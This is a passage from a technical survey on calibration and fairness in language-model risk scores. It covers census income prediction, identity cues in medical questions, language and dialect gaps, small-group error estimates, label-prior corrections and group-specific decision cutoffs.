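Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) made the main comparison of real groups in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They released folktexts, a software package that turns rows of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey into text. In their main test, they gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people, including race and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten facts don't determine a person's income, so a calibrated model has to give many intermediate probabilities. Exam questions don't test this ability, because each has a definite answer and an ideal model would always be certain.

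Cruz and colleagues obtained the scores in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they took the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, divided one of them by their sum, and averaged the result over both orders of the options. In the numeric version, they asked the model to state a probability.

When models answered multiple-choice questions, their ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for a simple logistic regression trained on 1.5 million other records. Base models gave scores clustered around 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22, although both ranked people equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86. Asking for a number instead improved calibration for most tuned models, and GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The ranking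 usually got slightly worse, probably because models gave only a few different numbers, which left many people tied.

The results by race cover white, Black and Asian people, the three largest categories in the data. Two tuned models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, had the largest gaps. Among people with the same true probability of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. A lender using a fixed threshold would therefore have required a higher true probability from Black applicants than from Asian applicants.

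Cruz and colleagues also subtracted each group's base rate from its average score. By the average-score identity, this difference is zero when scores are calibrated within the group. On this measure, base models favoured Black people, while tuned models put them at a disadvantage, except for the two tuned Gemma models, which predicted a high income for everyone.

A model can produce this reversal even if race doesn't affect its scores. If two groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a base model gives everybody 0.5, it overstates the first group's rate by 0.2 and gets the second's right. Tuning pushes scores towards the extremes, which inflates the scores of likely high earners and so favours the group with more of them. Race influenced the scores least of the ten facts. A single recalibration map for everybody can remove an error that depends only on the score, but the gaps in Mixtral 8x22B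 and Yi 34B would need a separate map for each group.

Later work also finds poor calibration, but the errors sometimes take a different form. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 31 data sets. The models' scores were often either too high or too low across the whole range, rather than too extreme at both ends.

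Recent tests found that newer models are still overconfident on average, but did not break the results down by group. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models overstated their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, had an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 59.6 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A group whose questions are harder for a model can therefore get worse-calibrated answers even if identity does not affect the model's answers.

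### Identity cues in medical questions

Changing only a cue within the same question rules out that explanation. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 multiple-choice questions about adult patients from the US medical licensing exam. To each case they added a sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", that gave the patient's sexual orientation (homosexual or heterosexual), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist) or a combination of these. The sentence was meant to have no bearing on the right answer.

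Nine models answered each question ten times, with the options reshuffled, and confidence was calculated from how much each model's answers agreed. It equals 1 minus the entropy of the answers, scaled so that ten identical answers give 1 and an even spread over the four options gives 0. Nine identical answers out of ten give 0.77. This confidence does not estimate the probability of being right, since even a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

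Testoni and Calixto's main measure is the Brier score, here applied to confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum over questions of (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The "homosexual" cue raised every model's Brier score by between 3.2% and 32.0%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported averages.

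| Model | Brier score without a cue | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" | Confidence minus accuracy, no cue (points) | The same with "homosexual" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 | +13.6% | +29.3% | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.10 | +13.5% | +32.0% | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.12 | +9.0% | +10.8% | +13.1 | +16.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | −1.6% | +6.0% | +3.5 | +3.5 |

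The "heterosexual" column is the right comparison because adding any sentence might distract a model. For the two 70B models, that column accounts for almost half of the rise. The rest is statistically significant, as is GPT-5.1's smaller difference between the two cues. GPT-5.1's starting score was so low that 6.0% is only about 0.004.

Testoni and Calixto interpret the increases as damage to calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For that reason, Petersen and colleagues advise against using it as a pure measure of calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. If its accuracy and confidence both fall to 0.8, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score rises to 0.16.

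Something similar probably happened here. With the "homosexual" cue, OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and its confidence by 5.5, which brought the two averages closer together. The gap hardly changed for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1. Averages can hide errors that cancel, but they suggest that these models mainly became less accurate and that their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest case of growing overconfidence, because its accuracy fell by 3.1 points while its confidence stayed almost the same.

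The evidence that combined identities do extra harm is mixed. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.6 points of accuracy when the patient was homosexual and Catholic, compared with 2.4 and 1.1 points when each cue appeared separately. For OpenBioLLM-70B, adding a religious label to "homosexual" slightly reduced the increase in the Brier score.

Testoni and Calixto also removed the answer options and had three models write their answers. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the "homosexual" cue, and its Brier score rose by 5.3%. In one case, it changed its answer for the cause of a patient's kidney failure from liver cirrhosis, which was correct, to an HIV-related disease that nothing in the description supported. It remained highly confident, so a hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have missed the error.

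Sexual orientation correlates with the risk of some diseases, so a model might be applying a real statistical association in a case where it misleads. The experiment shows that the cue changes the answers, but not why. It also can't show how well calibrated a model is for actual gay patients, because their records differ from other people's by more than one sentence.

### Languages and dialects

Studies of languages fall between the two designs, because researchers give a model the same questions in translation, but the change of language also makes the questions harder. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on human-translated questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. On a 15-language version of the MMLU exam questions, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages.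 The gap was much smaller for Qwen3 (0.121 in English and 0.137 in the others), and Olmo3 was slightly worse calibrated in English. In all eight families, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English.

Part of LLaMA3's large gap may come from how its confidence was measured. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as underconfident outside English, where its accuracy averaged 41.5%. If nearly all of its calibration error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 18%. When the probabilities of four options add up to 1, the highest must be at least 25%, so some probability must have gone to tokens other than the answer letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between English and other languages remained under other scoring methods.

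A model can also have a low ECE in a language and still be of little use to its speakers. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was only 0.082, the lowest outside English, but it answered just 27% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The model's confidence was low, in line with its accuracy.

Post-training makes models overconfident even in languages missing from the post-training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small models on data in widely used languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. With one tuning set, Gemma2-2B's expected calibration error, averaged over languages, rose from 0.051 to 0.317, while its average accuracy rose from 33% to 37%. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence increased without a gain in accuracy.

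Models' confident-sounding answers are also wrong more often outside English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tried to separate the effect of language from that of difficulty. Seven open models answered 500 exam questions in English and in each of 16 African languages. ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. Grimbly then narrowed the English set to the hardest questions, judged by the errors of 5,226 other models, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The AUROC gap almost disappeared, and ECE was now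 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English.

A third comparison, between questions of equal difficulty in English, left 54% to 91% of the AUROC gap in place, depending on how Grimbly measured and weighted difficulty. The models still got more of those questions wrong in the African languages, so this comparison can't show whether the language weakens the confidence signal itself or only makes the questions harder. It does show that the size and even the direction of a calibration gap between languages depend on which English questions are used for comparison.

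If a model answers only the questions it is most confident about, and its error rate must not exceed its overall error rate in English, it can answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. It could answer 51% if its confidence ranked the same answers perfectly. Grimbly also fitted a Platt map for each language, which cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share of questions the model could answer, because an increasing map cannot reorder answers within a language. The new scores reflected the model's weakness in these languages more accurately, but they were no more useful for choosing which answers to trust.

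Evidence on dialects mostly concerns accuracy. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. On matched questions from four data sets, its accuracy was 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points lower in dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that almost all models did worse in the less prestigious of two Egyptian dialects. Neither comparison measured calibration.

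Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured calibration on an Indian English task, where Jev had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of 22 models, at 0.063. But the task was to identify features of the dialect, so good calibration on it does not show that a model's confidence is equally reliable for applicants who write in Indian English and those who write in standard English.

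### Why small groups look worse than they are

ECE tends to overstate the error in small groups, which are often the ones an audit is meant to protect. Take a bin of n applicants who all have a true probability p of being qualified and a score of exactly p. Their scores are perfect, but the share who turn out to be qualified varies by chance, with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance deviations upwards and downwards cannot cancel. The absolute value of a normally distributed deviation averages sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. So

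average gap in a perfectly calibrated bin ≈ sqrt(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

If the true probability is 0.3, chance alone produces an average gap between predicted and observed rates of about 0.16 in a bin of 5 applicants and 0.01 in a bin of 1,200. An employer who sorted 50 women into ten equal bins and 12,000 men into another ten could therefore find an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.1 for the women and about 0.01 for the men, even if every score matched the true probability.

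The distortion shrinks as the true error grows. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, illustrate this with a calibration curve for a medical risk model. The estimate averaged 0.025 where the true error was 0.010, and 0.047 where the true error was 0.045. The distortion is therefore largest for small, well-calibrated groups, which an audit may wrongly report as mistreated.

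The studies above mostly avoid this problem. Cruz and colleagues used data on 160,000 people and compared only the three largest racial categories, and Testoni and Calixto used the same number of questions with every cue. The risk is greatest in audits of many overlapping groups, such as the 3,360 combinations of attributes in the multicalibration example.

One remedy is to compare samples of equal size. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) drew random subsets of the light-skinned patients' images, each the same size as the dark-skinned patients' set. On most measures of calibration, these subsets differed significantly from the full light-skinned set, although the model and patient group were the same. Subsampling gives both groups the same distortion but does not remove it. It also discards data, which may make a real difference between the groups undetectable.

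Other methods estimate the noise and remove it. In a perfectly calibrated bin, the squared gap averages p(1 − p)/n, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. Petersen and colleagues combine this correction with an automatic choice of the number of bins. In simulations, their measure depended less on sample size than earlier measures did. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use a smooth calibration curve instead of bins. Their most effective method shrinks the whole estimated error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the reduced errors plus the expected noise match the observed average. If noise alone could explain that average, the corrected error is zero. When the original estimates had little distortion, the method could make them slightly less accurate.

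Results also depend on where the bins begin and end. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, computes each group's ECE twice, once with bins of equal width and once with bins holding equal numbers of predictions, and reports whether the two results agree.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, dispense with bins. They sort a group's members by score and find the range of scores over which the differences between outcome and score add up to the largest total, positive or negative. Dividing that total by the size of the group gives the group's error, D. Its noise level, σ, is the standard deviation that the average difference between outcome and score would have under perfect calibration. The measure for the whole collection of groups is

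M = largest value, over all groups, of D(group) × σ(everyone)/σ(group)

M measures the error in the worst group, after giving less weight to groups with noisier estimates. For example, in a population of 10,000 with scores around 0.3 throughout, a group of 100 has ten times the noise level of the whole population, so an error of 0.10 in that group counts as 0.01. The discount makes statistical sense because chance alone produces an average error of about 0.07 in a perfectly calibrated group of that size. It is less suitable for a fairness audit, because M can stay low while a small group faces a serious error. Guy and colleagues expect users to fix the largest groups first, then smaller ones.

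Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error with its own confidence interval, which keeps small groups in the results and shows how uncertain their estimates may be. When they did this for 41 groups of young offenders in Catalonia, each with at least 100 people in the test data, the intervals were too wide for reliable conclusions about fairness. Only more labelled cases would fully solve this problem. By the formula above, reducing the average chance gap to 0.02 at p = 0.3 takes about 330 people per bin, or 3,300 per group with ten bins.

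## Experiments that apply one correction to every input

The easiest way to repair unreliable scores is to apply the same formula to every input. This correction is group-blind, meaning it ignores whom the input concerns, so an employer can use it without recording anyone's gender or race. Most experiments in this section test label-prior correction. Unless otherwise noted, the experiments do not change the model's weights.

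### Dividing out a preference for one answer

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced label-prior correction, under the name contextual calibration, to make GPT-3 less erratic. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new case to classify. For one small version of the model, reordering four examples of film-review sentiment could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training text. Together, these biases mostly shifted all scores in one direction. With one prompt, raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made the model 94% accurate.

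The correction estimates this shift without any labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt, but replace the case with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such inputs, one of them an empty string.
3. Divide each answer's probability on a real case by its probability on the empty one.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

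With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. The correction resets this probability to 50%. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues compared the correction to zeroing a scale and distinguished it from statistical calibration.

Suppose a model gives "hire" a probability of 0.75 on an empty application. The prior odds are then 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for two possible answers the four steps reduce to

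new odds = old odds / prior odds

The correction lowers the odds for an applicant who scored 0.80 from 4 to 1.33, which is a score of 0.57. It lowers the odds for an applicant who scored 0.70 from 2.33 to 0.78, which is a score of 0.44. Both applicants passed a cutoff of 0.5 before the correction, but only the first passes after it.

The correction is equivalent to raising everyone's cutoff on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all score above 0.5, but only 60 of the men and 30 of the women score above 0.75. The uncorrected model accepts all of them, which satisfies demographic parity. The corrected model accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women, although it has no information about anyone's gender. For a model with a prior against "hire", the correction would lower the cutoff, which could close a gap between the groups just as accidentally.

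The correction also cannot undo a penalty for belonging to a group. Suppose the two applications above were identical except that the first carried a man's name and the second a woman's. Their logit differences were 1.39 and 0.85. The correction subtracts log 3, about 1.10, from each, leaving 0.29 and −0.25. The name still makes a difference of 0.54, but both applicants would have been hired before the correction, and only the man would be hired after it.

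### Better estimates of the preference

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" is not a fully neutral input. On sentiment tasks, it tilted the correction of GPT-J, an open model, towards "positive". Correcting with "N/A" also missed preferences that come from a task's subject matter. GPT-J did not favour either "hate" or "neutral" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection.

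An alternative, domain-context calibration, averages the model's answers over 20 strings of random words from the task's own texts, each as long as a typical input. On a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally, it improved GPT-J's results by an average of 20% and GPT-3's by 18%. In the hate-speech example, a prior of 0.95 means the corrected model flags a tweet only if its original score was above 0.95. This would stop the model from flagging harmless tweets that scored 0.90 because of their vocabulary, but it would also let through hateful tweets with the same score.

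Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Batch Calibration* that empty text misleads a model when a task compares two passages. If both read "N/A", they match, so the model is more likely to answer that one follows from the other. Batch calibration therefore uses real inputs, averaging the log-probability of each answer over a batch and subtracting that average. It needs no extra runs of the model, and on 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 it outperformed the earlier corrections on average.

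Batch calibration assumes that the average input should come out neutral. If the two applicants above make up the whole batch, they get 0.57 and 0.43, almost the same as before. But two much stronger applicants, with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, would get 0.59 and 0.41, and the second would fail. An applicant's result therefore depends on who else is in the batch, and roughly half of any pool passes, whatever its base rate.

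Later variants address narrower problems. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the division to multi-token answers, because models can favour an answer for its length. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that one fixed prior doesn't account for differences between inputs.

Those differences can be political. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B whether texts supported or opposed a target such as Donald Trump, atheism or legal abortion. The models leaned in different directions for different targets and tended to mistake a cheerful tone for support. Telling the models to set aside their own attitude to the target hardly helped. On one data set, GPT-3.5's recall (the share of texts with a given stance that it recognized) had an average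 standard deviation across stances of 22.6 points without that instruction and 21.9 with it.

Li and colleagues concluded that a single prior would not work, so they trained a small separate network on labelled examples. It takes the text and the large model's answer and reasoning as input, and outputs a corrected answer. To keep it from learning the same shortcuts, they added rewritten texts, some with a different tone but the same stance and others with the stance reversed. They report less bias and higher accuracy. The large model's weights stay frozen, but the correction is now a second classifier that needs labelled examples, which label-prior correction was meant to avoid.

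In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) changed the model itself. They had GPT-4 write meaningless inputs, such as "Words without message", and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to give all answers equal probability on them. The training altered about 0.1% of the parameters. Too much training would make the model give all answers equal probability on every input, so they stopped after a single batch when they had no labelled examples to check against. Accuracy without further training rose by 9% on average. They say they were pursuing accuracy, not social fairness.

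### Results on instruction-tuned and newer models

Contextual calibration works less reliably on instruction-tuned models. In 2023, Fei and colleagues tested it on three tweet data sets with task instructions in the prompt, and it lowered the average performance of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 64.1 to 56.7. Calibrating with random in-domain words instead raised the average to 68.1.

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran the broadest test, covering ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families and 279 tasks. For one measure of label bias, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for each correct answer, then divided the standard deviation of those accuracies by the model's overall accuracy. If a model gets 90% of the "yes" cases and 50% of an equal number of "no" cases right, the result is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. With two or fewer examples in the prompt, every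 Llama 2 model scored 0.6 or more. Contextual calibration made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-tuned versions and sometimes in the base versions too. Domain-context calibration often helped, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples in the prompt.

Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and random words are very different from the carefully prepared inputs used in instruction tuning. They therefore estimated the prior from the solved examples in the prompt, removing each in turn and asking the model to classify it. With 8 or 16 examples, this left less label bias than the other corrections, though a considerable amount remained.

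Tests on newer models show that the damage depends on the task. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared corrections on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured label bias as the distance between the model's mix of answers and an even split, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The table gives the changes that contextual calibration produced on four of their ten data sets.

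| Task | Base: accuracy (points) | Base: label bias | Tuned: accuracy (points) | Tuned: label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, yes-or-no reading questions | +11.8 | −0.123 | +2.8 | −0.040 |
| SNLI, three possible answers | +11.7 | −0.029 | +1.2 | −0.095 |
| MMLU social science, four options | −14.0 | +0.348 | −1.0 | +0.090 |
| MMLU STEM, four options | −10.5 | +0.370 | −1.7 | +0.111 |

For the tuned model, contextual calibration reduced label bias on all six data sets with two or three possible answers and increased it on all four with lettered options. Reif and Schwartz's finding therefore tends to hold but has exceptions. The model had little label bias on the lettered exam questions to begin with, so a poor estimate of the prior could mainly make it worse.

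Bhatt and Ivanova's own method subtracts each answer's average log-probability over about 100 labelled questions, with each answer correct equally often. This avoids batch calibration's assumption about the pool, but it needs labels. When they reused corrections on another model in the same family or with another prompt format, only 10% kept at least 80% of their benefit. On another data set, 22% did. An employer who rewords the prompt or updates the model would have to estimate the correction again.

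In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, on sentiment and safety tasks with various pairs of answer words. In 45 of 86 settings, the model gave almost every text the same answer. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the text once the bias toward one answer was removed.

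If a model collapses to answering "hire" for every applicant, an audit of its decisions finds no gap between groups, even if the model scores women and men differently. Any such difference becomes visible only when a correction makes the decisions depend on the applications again.

### Hardly any tests measure demographic bias

In most of this work, "bias" means a preference for an answer, such as "yes" over "no". Zhao, Fei, Zhou, Reif and Schwartz, Bhatt and Ivanova, and Guo and Yuan did not compare outcomes for demographic groups.

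A rare exception is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which applied contextual calibration although calibration was not its subject. The researchers gave language models from RoBERTa to GPT-4 hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, in African American English or Standard American English. They divided the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" by those from the same prompt without a tweet. The corrected models still convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standard American English. When the crime was murder and the choice was between a life sentence and death, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death.

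The experiment does not show whether the correction narrowed or widened these gaps, because the uncorrected rates are missing. It does show that a substantial gap can survive. The algebra explains why. For any word w, the effect of dialect on its corrected log-probability, before rescaling, is

log [P(w | African American English) / prior(w)] − log [P(w | Standard English) / prior(w)]

and the prior cancels. The researchers used this as an advantage elsewhere in the study: their measure of how strongly a model associates a dialect with words such as "lazy" is a ratio of this kind, so a general preference for a word cannot distort it.

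BBQ is the obvious place to test whether label-prior correction reduces stereotyping. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built this set of 58,492 questions to measure stereotypes in model answers. A typical story mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The short version leaves out this information, so the correct answer is "Unknown". A longer version includes it. Each story also comes with the opposite question, in this case who was not forgetful. A model that picks the 78-year-old for both questions has a general preference for that answer, while a model that does so only for "forgetful" is following the stereotype. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) pairs questions in the same way in a Filipino version of BBQ.

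In the original tests on three models, accuracy on the longer stories was up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. There appears to be no published test of label-prior correction on BBQ. One can still work out what might happen. Suppose the prior for "Unknown" is low, as in this invented example:

| | 78-year-old | 22-year-old | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
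| Short story, before correction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Short story, after correction | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Longer story (the 22-year-old forgot), before | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Longer story, after correction | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

On the short story, the correction changes the model's answer from the stereotyped one to the correct "Unknown", so the model looks less biased. But it still favours the 78-year-old over the 22-year-old by five to three, and on the longer story the same correction replaces a right answer with "Unknown". A useful test would therefore have to count appropriate and excessive uses of "Unknown" separately, as *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) does.

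Researchers have also divided by a prior to measure demographic bias rather than reduce it. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) measures how strongly the language model BERT links men with programming. It divides the probability of "he" as the subject of "is a programmer" by the probability of "he" when the occupation is also hidden. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) reports that a similar method failed with names of groups. BERT's probabilities for rare words were tiny and inaccurate, so dividing by them produced enormous values that dominated the results. A label-prior correction could fail in the same way if its possible answers include the names of small groups.

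### Calibrating a model to human stereotypes

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured gender bias, but their experiment concerns confidence calibration because they used a recalibration map. They gave six open models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face" and compared the probabilities of the male and female pronouns. In their main data set, WinoBias, they replaced one of the two occupations with "person" to make the sentences less ambiguous.

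Three annotators and an expert labeled the more stereotyped version of each sentence, and a model counted as correct when it preferred that version. High accuracy in this experiment therefore means close agreement with human stereotypes, and perfect calibration means that a model's confidence in a pronoun matches how often people consider it the stereotyped choice.

Sabir and colleagues introduced a measure called Gender-ECE:

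Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE when the model picks the male pronoun + ECE when it picks the female one)

The average can hide a large difference, so the two parts are more informative than the total. The table shows both parts for all 771 WinoBias sentences before calibration, along with the models' agreement with the annotators.

| Model | ECE, male pronoun picked | ECE, female pronoun picked | Agreement before calibration | Agreement after |
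|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.150 | 0.179 | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.249 | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.438 | 0.156 | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.121 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.160 | 0.138 | 68.4% | not listed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.255 | 0.182 | 63.5% | 69.9% |

Four of the six models were worse calibrated when they picked the male pronoun. Sabir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models are less reliable for female pronouns, because they also grouped the sentences by the annotators' label. With that grouping, Gemma's ECE was 0.067 for male-labelled sentences and 0.895 for female-labelled ones, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Both results fit a model that nearly always picks the male pronoun, and does so with high confidence.

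Grouping sentences by label is a poor way to test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model can appear miscalibrated. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 on a set of sentences and 70% of them have a male label, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But among the male-labelled sentences, the observed frequency is 100%, so the model appears to be off by 0.3.

Sabir and colleagues fitted beta calibration on 385 of the sentences and tested it on the other 386. ECE fell to about a third, and agreement with the annotators rose, by 15 points for Qwen. A beta map can change the top answer, so a model that usually gives "he" the higher probability can switch to "she" on sentences where the difference is small. Gemma gained only 3 points, which could be chance in a sample this small. Gemma's scores barely separated male-labelled from female-labelled sentences, so the map moved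 most of them close to 0.5.

By this standard, the better-calibrated models were also more stereotyped. Sabir and colleagues say that beta calibration and similar techniques do not mitigate bias because they do not address its sources. But calibration fits scores to the labels, so different labels would have given a different result.

Suppose the labels came from employment records. If a model gives "he" 0.95 for surgeons and 70% of the surgeons are men, calibration pulls the score down towards 0.70. The model still expects a man, but it no longer exaggerates. (The map sees only scores, not occupations. If another, equally common occupation also scored 0.95 and 90% of its members were men, both would end up at 0.80.)

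Now suppose that every sentence appears twice in the labelled data, once with "he" as the right answer and once with "she". Whatever score s the model gave,

P(he | s) = 0.5

so the only calibrated map sends every score to 0.5. With this target, calibration removes the gender preference completely. That would suit sentences that say nothing about a person's gender, but it would ruin the model's answers wherever the context does settle the pronoun.

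Sabir and colleagues came close to this outcome by accident. When they tried temperature scaling on the stereotype labels, the fitted temperature was so high that all scores collapsed towards 0.5, and they counted this as a failure. Software that samples pronouns from these scores would have produced "he" and "she" about equally often, while software that always picks the higher-scoring pronoun would have behaved as before.

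The claim that calibration does not mitigate bias is therefore too strong as a general rule. Sabir and colleagues make a weaker claim in their appendix, that better calibration does not guarantee less bias, which is true for any target. Even with perfect labels, a shared map would not move the woman in the earlier example ahead of the man with the identical application.

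## Experiments that use group information to adjust decisions

The methods in this section use a person's recorded group, or an estimate of it, so they can undo a penalty for belonging to a group, which a single correction for everybody cannot do. Many are designed to equalize error rates rather than to make scores match outcomes, so they are not calibration in the strict sense, although several depend on calibrated scores. The language model's weights stay frozen unless otherwise noted.

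### A separate cutoff for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds and a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only an equal true positive rate, so that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. The paper also gives a post-hoc method for meeting either criterion. The method uses past cases with a known score, group and outcome to set cutoffs for each group. After that it needs only a person's score and group, so it is group-aware but works with any model. Hardt and colleagues argue that hiding the group from a model is ineffective because other features can reveal it.

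Suppose an employer scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 500 qualified people in the first group and 300 in the second. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and total number of mistakes under three rules.

| Rule | First group: TPR | First group: FPR | Second group: TPR | Second group: FPR | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.5 for everybody | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 420 |
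| Cutoff of 0.5 in the first group, 0.2 in the second | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 540 |
| Coin flip between 0.2 and 0.7 in the first group, cutoff of 0.2 in the second | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 640 |

With one cutoff for both groups, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. This can happen even if the scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) points out that moving a cutoff changes both error rates at once. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.2 therefore achieves equal opportunity but also lets in more unqualified people. The false positive rates are then 0.20 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. Because the scores separate qualified from unqualified people better in the first group, no pair of plain cutoffs equalizes both error rates, except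 by accepting or rejecting everyone.

The solution is to make the first group's decisions less accurate. The employer interviews everyone in that group who scores above 0.7, rejects everyone below 0.2, and flips a coin for the rest. A cutoff of 0.7 would give this group a true positive rate of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and a cutoff of 0.2 would give 0.95 and 0.70. With the coin flip, the group's rates are the averages of these, 0.80 and 0.40, which match the second group's.

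This treats individuals strangely, because a first-group applicant with a score of 0.65 gets an interview only if a random draw favours them, while a second-group applicant with a score of 0.25 is certain to get one. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that members of one group have no access to the random odds that members of another group get.

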